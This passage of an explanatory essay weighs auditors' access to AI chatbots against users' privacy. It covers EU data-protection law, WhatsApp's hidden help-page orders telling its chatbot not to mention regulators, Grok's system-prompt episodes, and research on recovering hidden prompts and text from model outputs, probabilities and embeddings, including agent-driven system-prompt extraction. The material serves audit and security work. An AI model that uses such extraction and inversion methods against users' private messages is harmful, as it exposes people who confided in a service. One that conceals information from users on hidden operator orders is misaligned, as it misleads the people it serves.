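The test can also favour the holder. In *Breyer* (2016), which the EDPB cites for its "insignificant" standard, the Court of Justice held that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort. A legal ban on inverting other people's data might therefore keep embeddings from being personal data for most holders. An auditor with special permission to invert them would still have all the duties that come with personal data.

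An audit can still be lawful, but the auditor needs its own legal ground. The duty to inform people arises when their data is collected, so a clinic that expects to give auditors its embeddings should mention auditors as recipients in its privacy notice from the start.

### Where the proposed EU changes stand

The definition of personal data has been in dispute since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Commission wanted to change the definition so that data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. The EDPB and the EDPS objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

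The Council of the EU, which negotiates for the member states, announced its own position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation. Earlier drafts indicate what governments had in mind. A June draft, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), has a new paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party who has, or can obtain, the means to identify people. Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, reports that under a September draft such data would not be personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. Such a rule would write the relative approach into the GDPR, and an organisation that acquired a working inversion tool might no longer be able to rely on it.

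These changes are not law. Talks between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. For now the old definition applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it.

The Council's position affects people in training data more directly. Rudl reports that it would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, if they have a "legitimate interest", though people could object. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called this "digital expropriation". Its founder, Max Schrems, had already complained in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. The change may be smaller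 than these criticisms suggest, since Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interest as a possible ground for training. But the opinion requires a developer to show that its interest outweighs those of the people concerned, and campaigners fear the new text will make that too easy to show.

### The auditors' reply

Auditors reply that confidentiality also protects wrongdoers, sometimes at the expense of the people it should protect. A shop that tells its chatbot never to mention a recall can hide the instruction from customers by calling it a trade secret. A developer that trained a model on patient files without permission can cite those patients' privacy as a reason not to open its training data.

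The principles used to defend confidentiality also leave room for audits. Nissenbaum accepts a new flow of information that breaks an existing norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Patients tolerate hospital inspectors reading their records because inspections make hospitals safer, and chatbot auditors could gain similar acceptance. The trade secrets directive exempts people who reveal misconduct in order to protect the public interest. A right to object to AI training is of little use to people who can't find out whether a developer used their records, and membership inference might reveal this.

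This reply is convincing for operators' system prompts, because an auditor can usually look for them in conversations the auditor started, which exposes only the operator's hidden text. It is much less convincing for users' messages, because recovering those exposes people who have done nothing wrong.

Privacy advocates answer that an audit, like a hospital inspection, needs a defined purpose and a limit. Under the GDPR, an organisation must specify why it is collecting personal data and may use only what it needs for that purpose. An auditor who relies on legitimate interest must also meet the conditions in the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. The interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real, not speculative. There must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the interests of the people affected must not override it.

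Under those conditions, a specific harmful answer may justify recovering its prompt, but inverting the clinic's whole database to see what turns up would be hard to defend. If the operator has a reliable log, the auditor should ask for the one entry that matters. If the question is whether a certain complaint ever reached the database, the auditor can compute an embedding of that complaint and look for a match without reading anyone else's. EU law already sets similar conditions for business secrets. According to the Council of the EU's summary, the Data Act requires companies to share certain data with users and third parties the users choose, even if it contains trade secrets, so long as the recipients respect confidentiality measures.

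Such limits suit an investigation that begins with a known incident. They work less well when the auditor is searching for problems that nobody has noticed yet, because the auditor can't say in advance which information will be relevant. The auditor can often test the model with invented prompts, as the agent in *AuditBench* did, instead of reading users' messages. But if a fault appears only in real conversations, the auditor can't look for it without reading what people wrote in confidence.

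## The case for disclosing instructions and training data instead

Advocates of disclosure want operators to publish their system prompts and developers to open their training data. A customer who suspected a hidden instruction could then look it up, and a novelist could search the data for a copied book. Outsiders would seldom need inversion, so fewer people would have a reason to improve methods that also work on private messages.

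Disclosure might also change what companies write. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026), an article for German IT professionals, advises operators to write only instructions they could bear to read on a front page. The advice came after WhatsApp's instructions to its support chatbot became public by accident.

### What WhatsApp told its chatbot

On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages in bulk, noticed text in WhatsApp's help pages that never appeared on screen. The company then read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and found 102 hidden blocks of instructions on 80 of them, as its founder reports in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026).

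Redact found the text in the source code of the pages, which anyone can open in a browser, and did not use inversion. Rijo (2026) reports in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* that the text was near an element whose name included "LLM", for large language model. The case shows what hidden instructions can contain, but it is not evidence that outsiders can recover them from a chatbot's answers.

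One block was about people who want to delete their account but have lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app, on the user's main phone. According to a visible note on the help page, WhatsApp removes deactivated accounts after 30 days and generally removes inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the US. The hidden text underneath repeated these periods and added three orders. The chatbot was not to recommend using another phone or suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually. The third order was "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

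Another set of instructions, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied whenever a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. The chatbot was then not allowed to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, discuss the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user had brought them up. It could still suggest a qualified legal professional.

Most of the other blocks were routine. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) mentions descriptions of paid plans and an instruction never to suggest entering a false age, which protects users. But it also mentions a block that made waiting "the ONLY correct answer" for someone who had lost their number.

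WIRED reported the findings on 19 October. Its journalists confirmed the text in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). Redact still saw the two main blocks on the evening of 15 October, but by early on 18 October WhatsApp had removed all 102. WhatsApp's spokesperson, Joshua Breckman, blamed a bug for the exposure and said the company wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The company did not disclose how long the text had been visible, according to Fonseca's *Chatbot do WhatsApp tinha ordens secretas* (2026).

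WhatsApp has a good reason to keep a support chatbot from giving opinions on lawsuits. But telling a user that a regulator exists is not legal advice, as KIberblick argues. WhatsApp itself tells users in its privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission. Redact did not test the chatbot's answers, so it is not known whether the chatbot obeyed the instructions.

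The case supports disclosure in a way that a harmful answer would not, because nothing in the chatbot's answer looks suspicious and no investigator would think of inverting it. Someone who has lost their phone is correctly told that WhatsApp will delete the account after 120 days. The answer leaves out the sentence about the regulator, and a published instruction would have revealed that WhatsApp had ordered the chatbot to omit it.

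But a rule that covered only system prompts might have missed these orders. They were attached to individual help pages, so WhatsApp may well have given them to the chatbot along with the page that matched a user's question. A useful disclosure rule would have to cover all the instructions an operator adds to a conversation.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has been a longer test of open instructions. In February 2025, users of the social network X discovered that its system prompt contained an order to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI did not try to stop users from seeing the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company removed the order after people pointed it out. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had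 changed the prompt without asking anyone, and defended keeping the prompts open.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about things like a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI traced this to another unapproved change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.

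In July, users objected to a new instruction in Grok's published prompts to assume that some information from the media was biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). On 8 July, Grok started posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Simon Willison, a software developer who collects and compares system prompts, looked for the cause in the published text and guessed that it was the line about biased media together with an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims (*55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*).

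xAI's investigation came to a different conclusion. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) recounts that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the harmful lines by experiment, including ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour changes. One of the lines it blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That line had never been in the published prompts, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed.

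If xAI's account is right, the published prompt led a careful reader to the wrong lines. The episode still supports disclosure, because anyone with the real prompt and access to the model could have run the same kind of experiment. But it also exposes a weakness of voluntary publication. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the company update the published copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

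Some behaviour doesn't come from an instruction. The same month, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was made by xAI, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company responded by adding an instruction to the prompt. Reading the earlier prompt would not have explained the behaviour, and The Decoder noted that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or the methods it used to shape the model.

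### Who publishes their instructions

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers did not. xAI may since have stopped updating its published prompts. A page on the tracking site SourcePulse, apparently from spring 2026, listed the last change to the collection as six months old.

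Anthropic has published prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024 and keeps the earlier versions online. Willison used this archive to compare the prompts of two successive models line by line. The archive also includes instructions on matters in which Anthropic has an interest. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. In the prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic instructs it to confirm the suspension if asked and to treat the export controls like any other political topic. Readers can judge whether these instructions are fair, which WhatsApp's users could not do until the bug.

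Anthropic's archive leaves out the versions for chats with web search. It also omits the descriptions of the tools available to the model, according to a finding by Willison that the Future of Life Institute cites. The archive doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude, such as an airline's chatbot, whose instructions can stay secret however open the model's developer is.

Makers of coding tools sometimes disclose instructions by releasing the program. Mistral's Vibe is open source, with its prompts in separate files that anyone can read. Willison also quotes OpenAI's base instructions for its coding agent Codex, which forbid it to mention goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant.

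Governments have begun to ask for system prompts, though not for their publication. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must include the system prompt in a model report to the EU's AI Office. In the US, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Under the order, a vendor can disclose the system prompt to the purchasing agency to be open about ideological judgments in its model, but it can offer specifications or test results instead.

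### Whether a leaked prompt is real

When companies publish nothing, people often rely on leaks. Some leaks are copies of files, as in the WhatsApp case. Others are text that a chatbot produced when somebody asked for its instructions. These are harder to trust because the chatbot generates them the same way as any other answer, so it may be copying its prompt or making up a plausible one.

Grok's denials are no more reliable. Engadget reports that Grok denied being programmed to promote the "white genocide" claims when CNBC asked it during the May episode. xAI then announced that somebody had changed Grok's prompt to make it produce those claims.

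Repeating the request helps show whether the extracted instructions are genuine. In July 2025, Willison tried several ways of getting the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, received the same text each time and concluded that it was probably genuine. A model would be unlikely to invent the same long text repeatedly. But it could repeat the wrong text, for example if it had found another product's prompt on the web.

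Something like this may have happened with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok. A user reported that it refused to show its system prompt, which seemed to contradict xAI's policy of openness. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault, and that the text in another user's screenshot might be the prompt of ordinary Grok 4, which the model had found by searching. Outsiders couldn't see enough of how the product worked to settle the matter.

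A stronger check is to test whether the product behaves as one would expect from the leaked text. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date even when a developer had not supplied it, which suggested that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. Another user extracted text that included the date and a wordiness setting of 3 out of 10. When Willison asked the model about that setting, it gave about the same number. This is good evidence for those two lines but much weaker evidence for the rest of the text.

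Even a genuine leak goes out of date. xAI removed the February instruction as soon as users complained, so a copy made the day before would no longer have matched the product. A journalist who finds an undated prompt online therefore can't assume that it explains an answer from last week.

### Searching the training data

Disclosing training data makes it possible to connect an answer with texts the model learned from, which no published prompt can do. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of these models and finds passages that also appear word for word in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes the method.

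Searching the data quickly is hard because it contains about 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Software can find a phrase in the index by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeating, which takes about 42 steps.

For each position in the answer, the tool looks up the longest run of tokens that occurs somewhere in the data. Many of these runs are uninteresting, since phrases like "at the end of the day" occur everywhere. The tool therefore gives each run $s$, made up of tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, the score

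$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the share of all tokens in the data that are $t_i$. Long runs and runs of rare words get low scores, and the tool keeps the lowest. It then fetches documents that contain them, ranks the documents by how closely they fit the conversation, and highlights the matching words in the answer. The whole process takes a few seconds.

A match proves that the words were in the data, but not that they caused the answer. The model may have learned the same fact from other pages. The tool also misses paraphrases, so an answer that repeats a novelist's plot in new words may produce no match. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

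For rights holders, open training data is far better than membership inference. A publisher who can search the data can check definitively whether each article is included, without the false positives that inference produces. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but a novelist can't tell from a summary of sources whether a particular book is included.

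Open data is much worse for the people described in it. OLMoTrace shows passages from the original documents, including any names or illnesses in them, so developers have to remove personal data beforehand. For Dolma, an earlier open collection, the Allen Institute searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, replaced them with placeholders, and deleted documents that contained many of them. A search can find these items because they have a recognisable format, but it would not catch a forum post in which somebody gives a former partner's name and diagnosis. Once people have downloaded the collection, the developer can't take the post back.

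A developer could keep the data private and offer only a search tool that shows whether a given document is in it. That would suit publishers but would be dangerous for medical records. Anyone with a copy of a patient's file could check whether it was used to train a model at an HIV clinic, and would get a definite answer where membership inference gives only an estimate. The service would have to verify that people were asking about their own records.

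### Checking what companies disclose

Disclosure cannot replace inversion when the hidden input belongs to a user. No company can publish its customers' conversations, so an investigator who needs to know what a particular person typed must get it from a log or reconstruct it. Disclosure also depends on the company being honest and keeping accurate records. xAI's published prompts were wrong in July 2025, an error that did not require anyone to lie.

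An auditor can check a published prompt without inverting anything. If the same model is available elsewhere, the auditor can run it with the published prompt and compare its answers with those of the live product. In the kettle example, with the same error rates for the test, this takes roughly 2,250 answers from each version because the auditor has to estimate both percentages by counting. This is tedious but much easier than searching through every possible prompt.

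A difference doesn't prove that the shop is hiding an instruction, because the shop may be using other settings, or the software may have added a document or today's date. A match is evidence only about the subjects the auditor tried. WhatsApp's instruction about privacy law applied only after a user mentioned something like a lawyer or a court, so questions about lost phones would not have triggered it, however many the auditor asked.

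Inversion becomes useful when the answers differ and the company can't explain why. The auditor then needs to recover only the line missing from the published text. This could greatly help methods like SODA, which work best on short texts, though they would still need the same access to the model. Publishing a system prompt also helps attackers, because someone who wants to read a user's message has less text left to recover.

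## How much of a hidden prompt can be recovered from a model's answers

An auditor can find a line that an operator omitted from its published prompt only if the line left a recoverable trace in the chatbot's answers. A thief trying to read a stranger's message faces the same limit. The better recovery works, the more it helps auditors and the more it threatens users. If it mostly fails, auditors have more reason to press for disclosure.

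SODA searches for each prompt from scratch and needs the target model's weights. Most other research uses learned inversion. Researchers send many known prompts to the target model and train a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct each prompt from the target's output. They test the inverter on outputs from prompts that weren't in its training data. Training can take a week, but afterwards the inverter guesses each prompt in a single pass, usually without access to the target's weights.

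The inverter also learns what people usually ask, so it fills gaps with plausible words. This helps with ordinary requests, but it can add details to the recovered prompt that weren't in the original.

### From one list of probabilities to dozens of answers

Morris and colleagues built the first inverter of this kind by training T5, a language model with 222 million parameters, on about 2.3 million prompts. It targeted two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each with 7 billion parameters. The base version continues text, and the chat version was trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

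The inverter used the 32,000 next-token probabilities that the target computed right after the prompt. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from the target's base version and 23% from its chat version. Its mistakes were often close to the real prompt. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter returned a question of the same form about J. D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, which would mislead an investigator about the prompt's subject.

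Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on the text of one answer per prompt, without probabilities. It recovered no prompt exactly, but it got many of the words right.

In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) made up for the missing probabilities by giving the inverter 64 randomly sampled answers to each hidden prompt. Each answer may reflect a different part of the prompt, so together they narrow down what it could have been. The inverter processes each answer separately before combining them, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers. Trained on only 30,000 prompts, it recovered 21% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat and 41% from the base version. Using 256 answers instead of 64 made almost no difference.

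The method is a greater threat to system prompts than to users' messages, because any customer can collect 64 answers generated with the same system prompt, while a thief will rarely have that many answers to one user's message.

The 21% figure also depends on testing the inverter with prompts and a model similar to those it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on two other collections of prompts, exact matches fell to almost zero. It recovered 9% of prompts exactly from the answers of GPT-3.5, a commercial model it had not trained on.

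### Why 100,000 probabilities contain only a few thousand numbers

Nazir and colleagues went back to using probabilities, but took them from many steps of the answer instead of one. The amount of data was an obstacle. GPT-3.5 Turbo has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, so the probabilities for a 32-token answer would come to more than 3 million numbers per prompt, though most of them are redundant.

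The model computes the whole list from its hidden state $h$, which is the list of activations at the last position after the last layer. Call the length of that list $D$. Every token $i$ in the vocabulary has its own fixed row of $D$ weights, $w_i$, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the same for every token. It therefore cancels when one divides by the probability of some reference token $r$:

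$$\log \frac{p_i}{p_r} = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each comparison of this kind gives one linear equation in the $D$ unknown numbers of $h$. Any $D$ independent equations determine $h$, which determines every other probability on the list.

An invented model with a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four words shows the effect. The score of "Yes" is the first number, the score of "No" is the second, the score of "Maybe" is their sum, and the score of "Sorry" is always zero. If "Yes" is ten times as likely as "Sorry" and "No" is three times as likely, then "Maybe" must be thirty times as likely, so looking up its probability would add no information.

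For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4,600 for $D$, so less than 5% of the list is enough to reconstruct the rest. They take $D$ + 100 tokens, chosen at random, because some tokens have nearly identical weights and give almost the same equation. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights. Without them, the equations give a scrambled version of $h$, but the scrambling is the same for every prompt, so the inverter learns to decode it.

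To check that the short version loses nothing, Nazir and colleagues first trained an inverter on a single step. It did at least as well as the original method did with the full list. On the base version of Llama 2, both recovered 27% of prompts exactly.

The saving allowed 32 steps in training and 64 in testing. More steps help because a model often repeats or paraphrases its prompt as the answer goes on. A single step right after the prompt may contain little usable information about a detail that comes up three sentences later. In one example, the prompt contained the word "afraid", and the inverter could recover it only once the answer reached the word "fear". Inverters trained on 16 steps also improved when given 32.

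### Strong and weak results

The gains on Llama 2 Chat were large. The code and dialogue prompts come from collections that the inverters had not trained on.

| Method | What the inverter reads | General instructions | Code prompts | Dialogue prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Probabilities, one step | 23% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text of many answers | 21% | 17% | 1% |
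| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities, one step | 24% | 3% | 2% |
| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities, 64 steps | 51% | 60% | 13% |

*Share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters.*

The 60% for code prompts is probably due largely to chatbots restating such requests in their answers. When asked for a Python script that finds the average of numbers stored in an array, Llama 2 Chat began by describing the script in nearly the same words, so the inverter only had to turn that description back into a request.

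Dialogue prompts indicate the risk to users better than programming exercises do, because they look more like people's private conversations. The method failed on 87% of dialogue prompts. Meta's extra training of the chat version seems to be part of the reason. With 16 steps in training and 32 in testing, the inverter recovered 35% of dialogue prompts from the base version and 10% from the chat version.

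A failed recovery can still reveal much of the prompt. One user asked for an email telling a friend about vacation plans and asking for advice. The inverter's version included the friend, the vacation and the request for advice, so a thief would have learned the substance. It also added that the vacation was "next month", which was not in the prompt. An auditor can catch such additions by comparing probabilities, as with SODA, but only if the original answer's probabilities are available.

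Nazir and colleagues recovered a smaller share of prompts from a newer model. With the same number of steps, they recovered 33% of general instructions from Llama 3 Instruct, against 45% from Llama 2 Chat, and 22% of code prompts, against 57%. They suspect that Meta's more thorough safety and instruction training makes Llama 3 harder to invert. That may be right, but the Llama 3 inverter also had half as many passes over its training data, so the comparison may understate how well the method works on Llama 3.

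The inverter also works less well on models it wasn't trained on. Nazir and colleagues measured this with token F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens the recovered and original prompts share, regardless of order. An inverter that scored 84 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 47 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 38 on a model from another company, Mistral. The text-based inverter of Zhang and colleagues scored 61 on the Mistral model. Getting the best results from probabilities therefore requires training a new inverter for each model, using outputs collected from a very large number of prompts. It also requires a service that returns probabilities or lets customers work them out, and a provider can remove that access.

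### With only one answer to go on

A journalist with a screenshot, or a thief with a copied email, has one piece of text and no probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* tested this case in 2025. Its method uses the target model as part of the inverter. A small trained component turns the answer into lists of numbers like those the target computes from words, and the target then generates the prompt from them. Because the target already encodes much of the relationship between prompts and answers, the small component needs only 20 to 30% of the training data that a separate inverter would.

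On eight collections of user prompts, the method recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from a single answer by Llama 2 Chat, compared with 4.0% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Recovery got worse as prompts got longer, and very few test prompts reached 120 words. The method also requires the target model's weights, so an outsider can use it on open models but not on the closed models behind the most popular chatbots.

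*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) recovers prompts without the target model's weights or probabilities. Its inverter learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it reads an answer from end to beginning and then continues into the prompt. It trains mostly on text that the target model generates, then on 400 real prompts with their answers. On 100 test prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it reached a token F1 of 64, compared with 21 for the best version of the method of Zhang and colleagues, though the older method recovered the meaning slightly better. *PTP* also reports an "exact match" score of 65, but that can't be the share of whole prompts recovered, because every perfectly recovered prompt has an F1 of 100, so the average F1 would be at least 65.

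Suhail and colleagues sampled prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens. The inverter's token F1 fell to 12 when they gave it answers from Llama 2 Chat. So the newest method does well when the attacker has trained on the right model, but badly when the attacker has guessed the wrong model or can't tell which one wrote the text.

### System prompts

An auditor is most likely to want a system prompt, but the results for system prompts are much weaker. Nazir and colleagues tested their best inverter on two public collections, one of role instructions and one of prompts from custom chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. Token F1 was 38 on the role instructions and 34 on the store prompts, compared with 89 on general instructions. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. Common words such as "you" and "the" count towards these scores, so a recovered prompt with scores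 like these may contain few of the words that matter.

Nazir and colleagues think the results were poor because developers train models not to reveal system prompts. Length must also matter. In this test the model answered only one fixed question, so most instructions had little chance to affect the answer. The store collection had only 29 test prompts, so its figures are rough. The researchers expect much better results once someone assembles a large and varied collection of real system prompts to train on. Advocates of disclosure are, in effect, asking companies to supply one.

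Recovering a hidden prompt's meaning is easier than recovering its exact wording. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each recovered system prompt would probably lead to outputs similar to the original's. In their main test 99% passed, but GPT-3.5 had written all the original prompts in that test to a common pattern. On real prompts from the GPT Store, about 66% passed. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* reports that GPT-4o approved 94% of its recovered system prompts, but only two of 500 matched the original exactly. None of the older methods in the comparison recovered any prompt exactly.

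A paraphrase of the hidden prompt is enough for a competitor who wants to copy a chatbot, but usually not for an auditor who suspects a hidden instruction, because a paraphrase tends to keep instructions that affect every answer and omit those that affect only a few. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user enters a certain keyword, and as a futurist after that. Someone who doesn't know the keyword would recover only the historian instruction. Inversion would also have missed WhatsApp's instruction about privacy law, unless the auditor happened to mention a lawyer or a court.

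### Commercial models in 2026

Almost all of these figures come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. They show that recovery is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it would succeed against a leading commercial chatbot with a long system prompt and a long conversation.

The closest thing to a current measurement covers a narrower kind of secret, a random number placed in the system prompt. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in April 2026. They told each model never to reveal its number, and all eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers then sent harmless requests, many of them for lists of numbers, and trained a separate decoder for each model to infer the secret number from the replies.

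The decoder recovered two-digit secrets every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered the full number in 82% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance for a random guess. It recovered nothing measurable from Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5.4 nano at four digits or more. These are best-case results, because Fairoze and colleagues report the request and decoder that worked best for each model.

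The leak seems to come from the instruction to keep the secret. If a model produces hundreds of two-digit numbers but never 47, that suggests 47 is the number it was told not to reveal. When Fairoze and colleagues put other numbers of the same length in the prompt, the decoder recovered only the protected one. More emphatic instructions could make the leak worse. For Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a one-line instruction with a wordy policy raised the share of digits the decoder got right from 5%, no better than guessing, to 64%.

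This is strong evidence that refusing to reveal a secret does not keep it safe. But the attacker has to know how long the secret number is, and requests for open-ended writing revealed almost nothing. Fairoze and colleagues did not test secrets in ordinary language, such as a name or an instruction, which have no short list of possible values.

Another test involved more ordinary private information. Some chatbots store facts about a user, such as a pregnancy, and add them to the prompt in later conversations. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from Claude Opus 4.6's routine replies which of 15 such facts were in the prompt. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, it detected 14% of the facts that were there. An AI judge that looked only for open mentions detected 8%. So the replies contain some hidden traces of these facts, but the traces were faint in this test, which used a single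 user profile.

It is also unclear whether better-trained models will be harder to invert. Llama 3's results suggest they will be, but Suhail and colleagues recovered far more from the chat version of their small Qwen model than from the base version, with a token F1 of 64 against 33. Fairoze and colleagues followed OLMo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model, through its stages of training and found that it leaked more at the end than at the beginning. The decoder's uncertainty about a two-digit secret was equivalent to choosing among seven or eight equally likely candidates after basic training, and among two or three after the last stage.

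The results may disagree partly because the tests measure recovery of different information. Training a chat model not to repeat its prompt removes clues about the prompt's wording, while training it to follow a confidentiality order strictly adds a clue about the protected value. This difference would not explain the Qwen result, which comes from 100 prompts to one very small model and needs repeating on larger ones.

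### Asking the model for its instructions

Someone who wants a system prompt can also try to get the model to print it. This works only if the model follows the user's request over the operator's instructions, whereas inversion uses answers that don't openly reveal any of the prompt. In the 2023 tests by Morris and colleagues, a fixed set of such requests never got a complete prompt out of Llama 2 Chat.

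Persistent attempts succeed much more often. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, had an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, try to obtain a 16-character code from the system prompts of 363 models. It succeeded with 296 of them (82%). The models came from a service that offers hundreds of models from many providers, including cheap and niche ones, so this is not the rate for leading chatbots. A model counted as leaking if a single attempt succeeded. For most of the remaining models, no attempt had succeeded by the time the study ended, which doesn't prove that they would resist further attempts.

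A customer who asks the model for its hidden prompt is probably a greater danger to an operator than one who trains an inverter. Asking also takes less work for an auditor and may produce the full wording, but the text could be invented or out of date and needs the same checks as any leak. Asking can't reveal what another user typed, because that message isn't in the asker's conversation. Inversion might recover it if the model's answer to that user is public or stolen.

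Security guidance now treats all such material as discoverable. OWASP (2026), a community that publishes lists of common software security risks, has updated its top ten for applications built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new edition renames "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and extends it to anything in the model's context that users are not supposed to see. According to SC Media, this includes developers' instructions, tool descriptions and policy information. The category would therefore cover instructions attached to individual help pages, like WhatsApp's.

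OWASP advises developers to assume that people could discover a hidden prompt, and to keep passwords, access tokens and other secrets out of it. It also warns against using the prompt as the only control on what a user may do. Zhang and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that nobody should treat prompts as secrets.

An operator can keep a password out of the prompt by storing it somewhere the model can't read, but an instruction has to be in the prompt to have any effect. Users have even less choice, because a chatbot can't explain a biopsy report it hasn't received.

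## How much text can be recovered from embeddings and internal activations

An answer can omit most of what its prompt contained, which is one reason inverters often fail to recover prompts from answers. Embeddings and internal activations usually preserve more, because a model computes them from every token of the text. Companies may also share them more freely than the text itself. A clinic may send embeddings of its notes to a hosting company, or a developer may let a safety auditor read a model's activations, and each may believe that it hasn't disclosed the text.

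### Guessing and correcting

The standard method for turning an embedding back into text is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It needs the target embedding $e$ and the ability to send other texts to the same embedding model $\phi$. It looks for the text

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\ e\big)$$

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. There are far too many possible texts to try, so vec2text works towards the answer in rounds:

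1. A first model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, guesses a text from the target embedding.
2. The software sends this guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a better guess.
4. The software repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new guess.

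One test text was a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Vec2text recovered it in four rounds.

| Round | Birth date and place in the guess | Occupation in the guess | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974, Erlangen | Artist | 0.85 |
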